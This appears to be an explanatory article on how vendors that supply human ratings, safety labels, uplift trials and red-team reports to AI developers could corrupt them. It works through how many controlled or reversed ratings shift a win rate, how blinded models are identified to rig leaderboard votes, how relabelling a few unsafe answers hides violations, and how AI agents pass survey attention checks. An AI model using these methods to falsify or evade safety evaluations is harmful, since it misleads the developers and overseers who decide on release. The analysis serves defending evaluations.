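# Corruption of vendor-supplied human evaluations and red-team findings

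## What vendors supply and how it reaches a release decision

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous behaviour before release, and they pay outside companies, or vendors, to do part of that testing. Vendors recruit people to compare a model's answers, judge whether an answer breaks a safety rule, take part in experiments, and attack the model in search of weaknesses. The developer (the company that builds the model and decides whether to release it) then acts on results that it did not produce and often cannot fully see. A vendor could therefore make a model look safer than it is without altering the model. No AI vendor is publicly known to have deliberately falsified a safety evaluation, but the way developers gather their evidence creates the risk.

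### The four products

A comparison rating is a person's judgment of which of two models' answers is better or safer. A rater might see two unlabelled replies to a question about getting past a neighbour's alarm and pick the one that gives less away. The share of such ratings that favour one model is its win rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains a real example, in which 25 people from defence, intelligence and security work compared the new model with an older one on requests about violent attacks. (A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing and risks.)

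To give a safety rating, a rater reads a single answer against a written policy and records whether it breaks the policy, and how badly. A chatbot answer that gave a fourteen-year-old tips for hiding an eating disorder would be marked as a serious violation. The violation rate is the share of tested answers that raters mark as breaking the policy. Software now does a lot of this grading, as it did for GPT-5's answers to forbidden requests, but developers still use people to check the software. When OpenAI checked an automated grader of factual errors this way, people agreed with it 75% of the time. The company inspected the disagreements, concluded that the software tended to catch more real errors than the people did, and kept using it.

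An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task by comparing them with a group that works without it. For example, one group of biologists might plan a difficult laboratory procedure using the model and the internet, while another uses only the internet. Graders then score the plans without knowing which group wrote them.

Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model fail, to find its weaknesses before others do, and the developer buys a report from them. Two outside groups spent two weeks testing GPT-5's connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email. They were looking for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or a message in the hope that the model will obey them, and they produced 47 findings. A report may also contain a null finding, where testers looked for a failure and found none.

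Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gets three of these products from one kind of supplier. It writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April, that it engages workers through "data work platforms" for preference selection (comparison ratings), safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It does not name the platforms there.

### One result from start to finish

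The Mythos Preview card also describes in fair detail an uplift trial in which Anthropic tested whether the model helped biologists write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The card names no outside company for this trial, so other tests are needed to show what changes when a vendor takes over a step.

Either the developer or the vendor may choose the test items. In this test, Anthropic picked the task and set the threshold for a notable result at an average of fewer than 1.8 critical errors out of a possible 18. Gray Swan, a company that builds attack tools and safety tests, drew the 1,810 attacks reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from its own collection. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, gave Anthropic a sequence-design task based on unpublished data. Using unpublished data keeps the answers out of the model's training data but leaves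 Anthropic with no public source to check them against.

Twelve biologists with PhD-level training worked with Mythos Preview, ten with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six with only the internet; none had a background in weapons or defence. In groups this small, one or two unsuitable recruits can shift the average. When a vendor does the recruiting, the developer normally sees only a headcount and a description of qualifications, and has to trust the vendor for the rest. Dyno also supplied the human benchmark for its evaluation, in which Anthropic compared its model with 57 people Dyno had tested since 2018.

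Control over a session depends mostly on whose software it runs on. OpenAI held some of the GPT-5 red-teaming on an internal testing platform and the rest through its programming interface and inside ChatGPT. A developer that hosts the session can keep the transcript, the full record of what the tester and the model wrote or did. A vendor that works through its own tools may hand over every transcript, a selection, or none. The developer's servers may still hold the model's side of the exchange, but not what participants wrote elsewhere or which sessions the vendor discarded. The developer still chooses which version of the model people test. Anthropic gave its biologists, who had 16 hours each, an earlier snapshot without safeguards, and relied on automated tests to argue that this snapshot was about as capable as the final model.

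Graders marked each protocol on a 96-point scheme that included the 18 critical errors. A developer that receives only the score, without the protocol, cannot dispute the grade. Even having the documents is not always enough. On the Dyno task, Anthropic had everything its model produced and sent it to Dyno for scoring. The scoring followed a formula, which leaves little room for opinion, but Anthropic still had to trust the measurements Dyno used.

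Aggregation was mostly arithmetic in the virology trial, where the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical errors and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. Fewer errors mean a more helpful model, and therefore a more dangerous one. Other evaluations require judgment at this step. OpenAI adjusted its GPT-5 comparison ratings by conversation and by rater before it reported a win rate. The 47 prompt-injection findings were narrowed to 10 "notable issues", and OpenAI does not state whether its own staff or the testers did the sorting.

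Written reports leave out most of the detail. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing GPT-5, with more than 70 specialists and automated tools that brought the total to almost a million conversations. OpenAI's system card covers this work in a few paragraphs. Reports also go through drafts. Eleos AI Research, an outside group, assessed the welfare of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Anthropic corrected the model's system card a day after publication because its account of Eleos's findings did not match the latest version of the group's report.

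The material a developer receives therefore varies with the product. For comparison and safety ratings, the developer usually has the answers, which its own model wrote, and a label for each. Expert red teams and trials may provide scores with comments, and an outside assessor may provide only a finished report. Developers seldom publish which of these they received. At Anthropic, subject specialists then write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and the file goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination of risk.

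### How much the outside evidence weighs

That officer works under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic lists automated evaluations, uplift trials, outside expert red-teaming and outside assessments as its sources of evidence. For Mythos Preview, the outside evidence seems to have mattered a good deal in biology but little elsewhere.

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release because of its hacking ability, which the company's own tests had revealed. Anthropic notes that its policy did not require it to withhold the model. Outside testers came to a similar view after the model became the first to complete their simulated attack on a corporate network, which they thought would take an expert more than ten hours. If a vendor had reported weak hacking skills, its report would have contradicted what Anthropic's engineers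 had seen. Two outside research groups, METR and Epoch AI, tested the model before release to help judge whether it could automate AI research, but Anthropic gave most weight to its staff's experience of using it every day.

One of Anthropic's two biology thresholds concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed this threshold and applied strong safeguards anyway, so a falsely low result from a vendor would have changed little. Similarly, OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it was.

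The other threshold concerns novel weapons that could do far more harm. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of it, relying on human judgment. More than a dozen experts probed the model and scored its help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic would have treated 4s from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful sign that the model might have the higher capability. The automated test for this threshold was less reassuring, because the model's average score on Dyno's task was above the 75th percentile of human participants. Anthropic also writes that the model has reached the top of many of its most concrete, objectively scored tests, which leaves more of the assessment to people's opinions. A corrupted result would do the most damage in cases like this, where the developer relies on the raters and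 has not already assumed that the model has the dangerous capability.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports more than 5,000 hours of outside red-teaming by over 400 testers and experts, an average of roughly 12 hours each. The campaigns prioritized violent attack planning, prompt injections, biological weapons and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals).

Practice in late 2026 looks similar, though more vendors are named. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that most evaluations were done in-house and that outside evaluators' input contributed to launch decisions. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop its virology tasks, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety supplied a test with images, and METR examined the model's capacity for AI research. The platforms that supply crowd workers are still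 unnamed. Another named firm, Frontier Design Group, ran an exercise that paired five biologists with specialists in language models and asked them to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Along with the scores, the firm supplied the interpretation that generalists with the model largely made up for their lack of expertise, and Anthropic adopted it as its own.

Other recent system cards report outside results more briefly. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers external testing of AI research ability in one sentence, reporting that the findings were consistent with the company's own. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports Gray Swan's estimate that attackers with 15 tries per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the previous model.

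In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card for Anthropic's November release, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. Graders in the card's biology exercise estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross the novel-weapons threshold but asks what higher number would have counted as crossing it. Without a stated cut-off, outsiders also cannot tell how far someone would have to distort a vendor's figure to change the decision.

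### First, second and third parties

Auditors sort evaluations by who carries them out. A first-party evaluation is one a developer runs on its own model. A second party has a contract or some other business tie with the developer, so a paid vendor is a second party, however expert its staff. A third party has no such tie, and a government testing body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos 5.2, comes close to the ideal.

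Developers use the terms more loosely. Anthropic uses "third-party" for red-teaming by outside experts in general, and system cards seldom state which testers the developer paid. Some relationships are hard to classify. Microsoft's red team does not belong to OpenAI, for example, but Microsoft is a major investor in the company. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release, but they were trying the model on their own work rather than running commissioned safety tests.

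Whether an evaluator is a vendor or a third party matters because their incentives differ. A vendor that hopes for another contract has a reason to please the developer, or at least to avoid delaying a launch. A third party has less reason to please the developer, though it needs the developer's permission to see a model before release. Either could still have a dishonest employee or suffer a break-in.

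### Compromised, careless or simply in disagreement

A vendor is compromised if somebody deliberately distorts its results. That person may be a manager protecting a contract, an employee acting alone, or an intruder who alters scores in the vendor's systems. In the last two cases, the vendor's management may not know about it.

Careless work can produce the same wrong numbers as fraud. Raters click through without reading, or a grading script has a bug. Developers make such mistakes in their own testing too. Anthropic found that graders on a hacking benchmark had marked successful attempts as failures, so earlier scores understated what some models could do. OpenAI had to revise GPT-6 Astra's health scores because of a misconfigured evaluation. An outsider who saw only the wrong scores could not have told either mistake from fraud.

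Experts can also disagree widely and honestly. When chemistry specialists tested Claude Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, a 3 on the 0-to-4 scale, and a third gave it a 0. Anthropic published all three scores, and nothing suggests that any of them was insincere. But a bribed expert would also submit a very low score for dangerous capability, so one surprising rating proves very little by itself.

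Corrupted results can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is. A vendor might exaggerate the dangers to sell more testing, and a rival's agent might do so to delay a launch. Results that understate violations or dangerous capabilities are the greater worry, because a good score gives the developer less reason to check the underlying answers. A false alarm takes time to resolve, but it does prompt that check. When GPT-5.5 scored worse than its predecessor on hateful content, OpenAI investigated and traced the drop to translation requests that did not break its rules. When one of the GPT-5 models did worse on sexual exploitation, the company's researchers read the outputs and judged the violations real but of low severity.

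## Tilting comparisons between two models

Comparison ratings are probably the easiest of a vendor's products to tilt. Each rating is a single click, and the developer reduces all of them to one percentage. The more of those clicks a dishonest party controls, the further it can move the percentage. With only two models, the effect is easy to calculate.

### From clicks to a win rate

In OpenAI's test of attack planning, the 25 red-teamers typed their requests into an interface that sent each one to both gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, and its predecessor o3. The interface showed the two replies together without naming the models. The testers chose their own topics, from the physical security of sensitive sites to weapons, and tried tricks such as posing as an authority with a legitimate need. They marked which replies were safer during the conversation and wrote a fuller assessment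 when they ended it.

OpenAI adjusted these ratings by conversation and by tester, presumably to keep testers who wrote a lot from outweighing those who wrote little. It does not publish the formula or the number of ratings. The testers judged gpt-5-thinking the safer model in 65.1% of comparisons (95% interval, 63.7% to 66.5%). OpenAI attributes the result to how much detail each model gave and to the newer model's training, which favours a safe partial answer over a flat refusal.

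### The effect of a controlled share

Suppose that honest raters would prefer the new model in a fraction *p* of comparisons. Call this the true rate, although it is only what honest people would report and they may be wrong about safety. A compromised vendor controls a fraction *q* of the ratings, the controlled share, and always marks the new model as safer. Those ratings are all favourable. The remaining 1 − *q* are honest, and a fraction *p* of them are favourable too. Adding the two groups gives

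reported rate = (1 − *q*)*p* + *q*

The vendor gains *q*(1 − *p*), because a controlled rating makes a difference only where an honest rater would have picked the old model. If *r* is the reported rate, the controlled share needed to reach it is

*q* = (*r* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

The same calculation can be done with OpenAI's 65.1% as *r*. If honest testers had seen no difference between the models, the true rate would be 50%, and *q* would have to be 0.151 / 0.5, or about 30%. With 25 equally weighted testers, that means 8 people. If the new model had been somewhat worse, with a true rate of 45%, *q* would have to be 0.201 / 0.55, or about 37%. That means 10 people, since nine would have raised the rate only to 64.8%. This is a hypothetical calculation from a published figure. Nothing suggests that any of these testers was dishonest, and OpenAI names no vendor for the campaign.

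Corrupting eight or ten security professionals would take a sizeable conspiracy, but a vendor would seldom need to manufacture a lead that large. If the true rate is 45% and the developer only wants to know whether the new model is no worse than the old one, three dishonest testers out of 25 raise the reported rate to just under 52%. If the true rate is 48%, one dishonest tester raises it to 50%.

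Using dishonest raters is also an inefficient way to tilt a comparison, since many of their ratings would have favoured the new model anyway. A manager or an intruder who can see the finished ratings can pick out the unfavourable ones and reverse or delete them. The table gives the share of all ratings that each method would have to affect to produce a reported rate of 65.1%.

| Method | True rate 50% | True rate 45% |
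|---|---|---|
| Use raters who always favour the new model | 30% | 37% |
| Reverse unfavourable ratings | 15% | 20% |
| Delete unfavourable ratings | 23% | 31% |

Deletion needs more ratings than reversal but is easier to justify, because vendors routinely throw out work they consider careless. A rater who never prefers the old model is conspicuous, so a cautious vendor might have its people choose the new model 80% of the time. The last term of the formula then becomes 0.8*q, and moving a true rate of 50% to 65.1% takes half of the ratings, or 13 testers out of 25, which is more than if they always chose the new model.

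The narrow 95% interval measures only sampling error, which is how much the percentage might have moved if OpenAI had collected a different batch of ratings from the same source. It therefore does not rule out any of these problems. The usual calculation needs only the reported rate and the number of ratings. A margin of 1.4 points either way is about what 4,500 independent ratings would give, and it would be the same if eight of the 25 testers had been lying. Collecting more ratings from the same testers would narrow the interval but would not correct any bias from false ratings.

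A more careful method is to treat the tester, rather than the rating, as the unit, since one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. If eight testers always chose the new model and seventeen split evenly, that interval would run from about 57% to 75%, which is a good deal wider but still excludes a tie.

### Careless and invented ratings

A rater who clicks without reading favours neither model. If a share *f* of the ratings amounts to coin-tossing, half of that share goes to the new model by chance:

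reported rate = (1 − *f*)*p* + *f*/2

Random ratings therefore multiply the distance from 50% by 1 − *f*, whichever side the true rate is on. They cannot make a worse model appear better, and they also understate real improvements. If 30% of ratings were random, a reported 65.1% would mean a true rate of about 72%. Random ratings do harm when the developer is looking for a regression. With 500 ratings and a true rate of 45%, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, so honest raters would show the new model to be clearly worse. If 30% of them click at random, the reported rate rises to 46.5% and the interval includes 50%, so the developer sees no significant difference even though nobody intended to deceive them.

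In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) measured this kind of damage on a public ranking of chatbots. They found that models can move by up to five places when only 10% of votes are poor, whether those votes come from apathetic visitors or from people trying to promote a model.

The formula assumes that the interface shuffles the two answers. If the new model always appeared on the left, a lazy rater who always clicked left would vote for it every time. The formula also assumes that invented ratings are random, but they may not be. A worker who passes the task to a chatbot submits the chatbot's choice. If the new model's style leads the chatbot to choose that model in a fraction *m* of cases, the last term becomes *fm* instead of *f*/2, and every worker who uses the same chatbot pushes the result in the same direction. If someone tells the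 chatbot which model to favour, its ratings are part of the controlled share.

### Software that passes as a person

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) made the possibility harder to dismiss. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that takes online surveys by itself. One part reads the page and enters the answers, with plausible reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, with a prompt of about 500 words. It receives an invented identity, with details such as age, education, income and home state, and keeps a record of its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent with them.

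Westwood gave the program 20 attention checks, which survey companies use to catch bots and people who are not reading. The program took each check 300 times, with a new identity each time, and made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi. The program always typed 17. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are too hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly, because completing them would have revealed it as a machine.

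The programmed respondent was also easy to steer. When Westwood added one sentence forbidding answers that were negative towards China, the share of runs that named China as America's main military rival fell from 86.3% to 11.7%. Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each, and calculated that 10 to 52 programmed respondents, or roughly 1% to 3% of a sample, could have changed which candidate was ahead. So few would have been enough because the race was nearly tied, just as one tester in 25 can hide a small regression because the two models score almost the same.

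Survey researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that finishing one questionnaire is much easier than staying on a commercial panel, where the company tracks each respondent's identity, device and behaviour over time. Westwood did not test the program against this tracking. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their letter. One of the letter's authors works for Prolific, a company that supplies online participants, and another used to advise it.

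Later measurements support the critics in part. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that worked. Every run of three commercial AI agents with simple instructions failed at least one of the five, while only 2.4% of the people failed any. The researchers then surveyed respondents on seven platforms, where the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that drew on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A study that Prolific paid for found lower rates, with under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies looking machine-written, compared with 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood complained to Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*) that outsiders could not check Prolific's detector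 and that the company had a financial stake in the answer.

The better panels seem to keep most bots out for now, but they have a harder time with people who use a chatbot for part of the work. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, which suggests chatbot use but doesn't prove it. These are mostly small frauds for small sums. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026), a commentary on the seven-platform study, describes the culprits as participants hoping to earn a few dollars. People also cheat without AI. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports a trade in Mechanical Turk worker identities on Facebook.

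All of this work assumes that the company running the panel is trying to catch the impostors, but a vendor that invented its own raters would also be running the identity checks on them. Zhang and colleagues also commissioned one agent from a designer who knew all their tests and could practise against them, and those tests never detected it. They were not very worried, because the agent took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that people finished in about 8, and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. Someone cheating on surveys for the payment would lose money, but a vendor charging a developer for specialists' time could easily afford the agent, and might well have written the tests itself.

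The evidence does not extend to OpenAI's campaign. None of these researchers had a program pose as a former intelligence officer through a long conversation, and 25 specialists a developer can call are much harder to invent than an anonymous crowd.

### How well blinding works

Hiding the models' names should defeat a dishonest rater, who cannot favour a model without knowing which answer is its own. Let *a* be the proportion of comparisons in which a controlled rater correctly picks out the new model's answer and votes for it. Then

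reported rate = (1 − *q*)*p* + *qa*

With perfect blinding, the rater can only guess which model is new, so *a* is one half and a bribed rater does no more damage than a careless one. If the rater always recognizes the new model, *a* is 1 and blinding gives no protection.

Researchers have estimated *a* on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models that the site picks. The visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names.

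Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found the names easy to guess. Asking "Who are you?" worked more than 90% of the time, but the site discards votes where the answer gives the model away. So they collected 50 answers to each of many prompts from 22 models and trained a simple classifier on little more than which words each answer contained and how often. With well-chosen prompts, it identified the target model with over 95% accuracy. Prompts in mathematics or in languages other than English were especially revealing.

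They then simulated an attacker on records of about 1.7 million past votes, assuming 95% accuracy. Lifting the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, and lifting the last-placed model, ranked 129th, by four places took 381. The attacker had to submit 206,000 prompts to cast those 3,127 votes, because the site seldom drew the target model. Without defences, the main cost was building the classifier, at about $440.

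Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to use the other votes as well. It depends on how the site turns votes into a ranking. Each model has a score, and the site fits all the scores together so that the gaps between them match the votes as closely as possible. Under this Bradley–Terry model, the chance that model *i* beats model *j* is

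1 / (1 + e^−(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*))

where *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are their scores. With two models the score gap is just the win rate on another scale, and 65.1% corresponds to a gap of 0.62. With many models every score depends on the others. If a rival loses to some third model, the rival's score drops, and a model just below it can move up without having taken part.

Min and colleagues therefore voted in every match, choosing whichever result helped the target model. In simulations with 20,000 rigged votes and the models' names known, this raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker rigged only the target's own matches. The target gained five or six places even when it appeared in none of the rigged matches. In a more realistic test, with 25 models and a classifier guessing their names, the target gained an average of five places when the attacker had the full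 voting history and three when the attacker saw only the public scores.

The models in those experiments are old, but newer ones are no harder to identify. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) trained a detector on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Given one answer from the target model and one from another model, the detector identified the target's answer between 89% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the set of prompts. They designed the method to detect more than word counts, because a site can look for the same obvious cues as an attacker and give less weight to suspicious votes.

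Huang, Nasr and colleagues told Chatbot Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. The site already had protection against bots, limits on how fast a user could vote, and a system for spotting malicious users. It began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell humans from software. At the time, its operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

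Statistical defences let some attacks through. One compares a user's votes with those of ordinary users, but an attacker can evade it by following the public ranking whenever the target model is not involved. Publishing slightly wrong scores makes this evasion detectable, but also makes the ranking less accurate for everyone. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted a strong historical pattern, but their attack still gained six or seven places under the strictest filter.

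### How few votes decide a close ranking

A handful of honest votes can also decide a ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated the influence of each vote, removed the most influential ones, and recalculated the scores exactly. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both removed votes, the version that moved into first place had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Removing three votes changed the top five.

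Results from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, are more encouraging for developers who hire specialists. Expert annotators compared six models on it, and changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of the 3,355 votes (2.7%). The researchers attribute this robustness to the experts and the questions. The gap between the leading models also matters, because a near-tie is easy to reverse no matter who did the rating.

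*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for deliberate voting in simulations on more recent data, about 100,000 LMArena votes. Manipulated votes numbering under 2% of the total could raise many models by two or three places. With 10%, some models rose by as many as 20 places.

These percentages do not apply to a result like OpenAI's. If the true rate in a two-model comparison were 50%, a vendor would have to delete 23% of the ratings to report 65.1%. But a developer choosing between two late versions of the same model may well see a split of 50.5% to 49.5%. A vendor could then decide the winner by excluding a single rater for poor quality, and could do so in good faith.

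### When the attacker runs the raters

The attackers in these experiments are outsiders who have to get past the website's defences, guess which models they are comparing, and wait for their target to come up. A company that recruits and manages the raters has few of these problems.

The vendor may not have to guess which model wrote each answer. If its own software displays the answers, it already knows, and blinding hides the models' identities only from the raters. If the developer hosts the session and withholds the names, the raters still have only two models to tell apart, and the older one is usually available to the public, as OpenAI's o3 was. Staff can learn how it writes in an afternoon and treat the other answer as the new model's. If they identify the models with the 95% accuracy of the early classifiers, the controlled share needed to turn a tie into 65.1% rises from 30% to 34%,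 or from 8 testers to 9. At 89% accuracy, the bottom of Cho and Kim's range, the vendor needs 10 testers.

The vendor also wastes no effort, because every comparison in a two-model campaign includes the new model. The simulated attacker on Chatbot Arena, by contrast, had to submit about 66 prompts for every useful vote.

Logins, CAPTCHAs and voting limits don't help against a corrupt vendor, because its raters are real people with genuine accounts who are supposed to submit hundreds of ratings. Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that a well-funded attacker could hire many users to vote and escape detection, and a vendor has already hired its raters. Comparing each rater with the crowd is also less useful, because it depends on most of the crowd being honest and independent, and a single vendor may have recruited, trained and paid everyone in it.

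The same paper points out that evaluators face a trade-off between realism and control. An open website gets realistic prompts from a wide public but cannot vet its voters. A closed panel gives more control over who the raters are and what they are paid for, but is somewhat less realistic. When a developer uses a vendor, the vendor has much of that control.

A vendor can also tilt a comparison without giving any false ratings. In what Fleisig and colleagues call strategic prompting, an attacker finds a kind of prompt on which the favoured model does unusually well, submits only prompts of that kind, and votes honestly for the better answer. The attacker doesn't need to know which model wrote which answer. The researchers tested the method using language, repeating comparisons in whichever language suited each model best.

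The same thing can happen when testers choose their own topics, as OpenAI's did. If a new model is much more careful than the old one about explosives but slightly less careful about stalking, a campaign that spends nine in ten conversations on explosives will show a high win rate for the new model. A manager could arrange that on purpose, or it could happen because most of the people available that month were former bomb-disposal officers. Regrading the transcripts would not show which had happened, since every rating would be correct either way.

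## Rating unsafe answers as safe and understating dangerous capability

A win rate ranks two models, but the better one may still be unsafe, so developers also look at the violation rate. Because violations are usually rare, a vendor can change this rate a lot by relabelling a few answers. Uplift trials have a similar weakness, since one person's score can decide the result.

### Thirty labels in a thousand

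Suppose a developer sends a vendor 1,000 answers and will release the model only if no more than 1% of them break the policy. An honest grader would find 40 violations, a rate of 4%, and the model would fail. If the vendor relabels 30 of those 40 answers as safe, 10 violations remain and the model passes.

By changing 3% of the labels, the vendor has hidden 75% of the violations. If the developer compared the vendor's labels with an honest grader's, the two sets would agree on 970 of the 1,000 answers. This 97% agreement is high mainly because 960 of the answers are actually safe. A vendor that marked every answer safe without reading any of them would still reach 96%.

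A true rate of 4% is realistic. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), an automated judge labelled 1,535 of 41,944 prompt-answer pairs from several model families as harmful, or 3.7%. The worst family, Google's Gemma, averaged 5.55%.

Researchers often correct for easy agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

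Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In the example, *pₑ* is 0.04 × 0.01 + 0.96 × 0.99, or about 0.951, so kappa is only 0.39. This low kappa is a much better warning than the 97% agreement, although honest raters sometimes score no higher.

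How many people have to be dishonest depends on who handles the violations. If corrupt raters receive answers at random and mark them all safe, they would have to rate 75% of the answers for the model to pass, because nearly everything they see is already safe. But if ordinary raters pass every answer they flag to a supervisor, the supervisor sees just 40 answers and can mark 30 of them safe without help. Having several raters judge each answer doesn't help much against an intruder in the vendor's database. If three people had flagged each violation and the majority decided, the intruder would have to change two labels on each of 30 answers, or 60 of 3,000 labels.

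### Avoiding an outright false label

A vendor can often get an unsafe answer passed by understating its severity, which is less risky than rating a bomb recipe safe. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses a ten-point scale on which 5 and 6 mean ambiguous or borderline help, and 7 and 8 mean clearly unsafe help that lacks full operational detail. If a developer counted scores of 7 and above as violations, a vendor could clear an answer by scoring a 7 as a 6. Doing this to 30 answers in a batch of 1,000 would lower the average score by only 0.03.

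Agreement statistics for graded scales tend to understate this kind of misrating because they give partial credit for near misses. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which followed harm ratings across eight model releases, found generally strong agreement, especially when the statistic accounted for the order of the scale. Treating a 6 and a 7 as close is sensible in research, but it is a poor way to check a vendor when the pass mark lies between them.

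Another method is to mark an answer "unclear" and leave it out. In the example, the vendor would have to remove 31 violations instead of 30, because each removal also shrinks the total, and 10 out of 970 is still slightly over 1%. Leaving items out can be proper. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of how safely chatbots act as counsellors, had two experts judge a sample of answers. It dropped neutral verdicts when calculating agreement and reported how many items were left.

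If a vendor reports how many answers it marked unclear, the developer can compare that number with published results. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), two annotators found fewer than 1% of answers ambiguous. By that standard, 31 in a thousand would be suspicious, though other policies and subjects may produce more unclear answers. The developer can remove the incentive to mark violations as unclear by counting every unclear answer as a violation until its own staff have read it.

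The vendor may also write the instructions that turn a policy into a rating task. If the policy forbids help with violence but the instructions mention only step-by-step plans, raters who follow them will pass answers that suggest a target or a time. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested the effect of instructions on nine language models that labelled toxic text from five datasets. When given a narrower definition than the task required, the models flagged fewer items but were just as confident. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate AI-generated images and concluded that guidelines also influenced which images the raters flagged.

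False labels are harder to notice when they are concentrated in one subject or language. Suppose the 1,000 answers cover ten subjects equally, and 31 of the 40 violations concern self-harm. The vendor rates 30 of those 31 as safe and labels everything else honestly. A developer that rechecks only the other nine subjects will find no errors. Overall agreement will be 97%, although agreement on self-harm will be only 70%. Similarly, if the worst answers are in Amharic and nobody at the developer reads Amharic, the vendor's raters may be the only people who know what those answers contain.

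Honest raters also have blind spots, so missing unsafe answers in one subject doesn't prove that a vendor's ratings were corrupted. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three automated safety judges on models that look up documents before answering. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks and financial crime than the other two judges did, but more about explosives and chemical weapons.

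### How much honest raters disagree

A vendor challenged over its labels can reply that safety is a matter of judgment, which is partly true. The DICES dataset, which Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, was an early attempt to account for differences in judgment. It includes many people's separate ratings of each chatbot conversation instead of combining them into a single label.

More recent work suggests that agreement depends heavily on how difficult the answers are to rate. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated answers on a five-point harm scale and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80, which is high. (Alpha is related to kappa and can handle many raters.) The answers included plain refusals, which are easy to agree on. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) instead chose prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Its human annotators reached a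 kappa of 0.55, and 27.5% of the prompts received a different safe-or-harmful verdict from the one in the original dataset.

Automated judges do not agree with one another much better than people do. Pairs of judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* had kappas between 0.47 and 0.66. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the answers in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The researchers expect human annotators to disagree more, and they estimate that new annotators would change 3,000 to 6,000 of the dataset's labels.

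Against this background, a change to 3% of the labels is hard to notice. Even a kappa of 0.39, as in the example, can occur without tampering. *MHSafeEval* compared an automated judge with two experts and reported kappa between 0.33 and 0.39.

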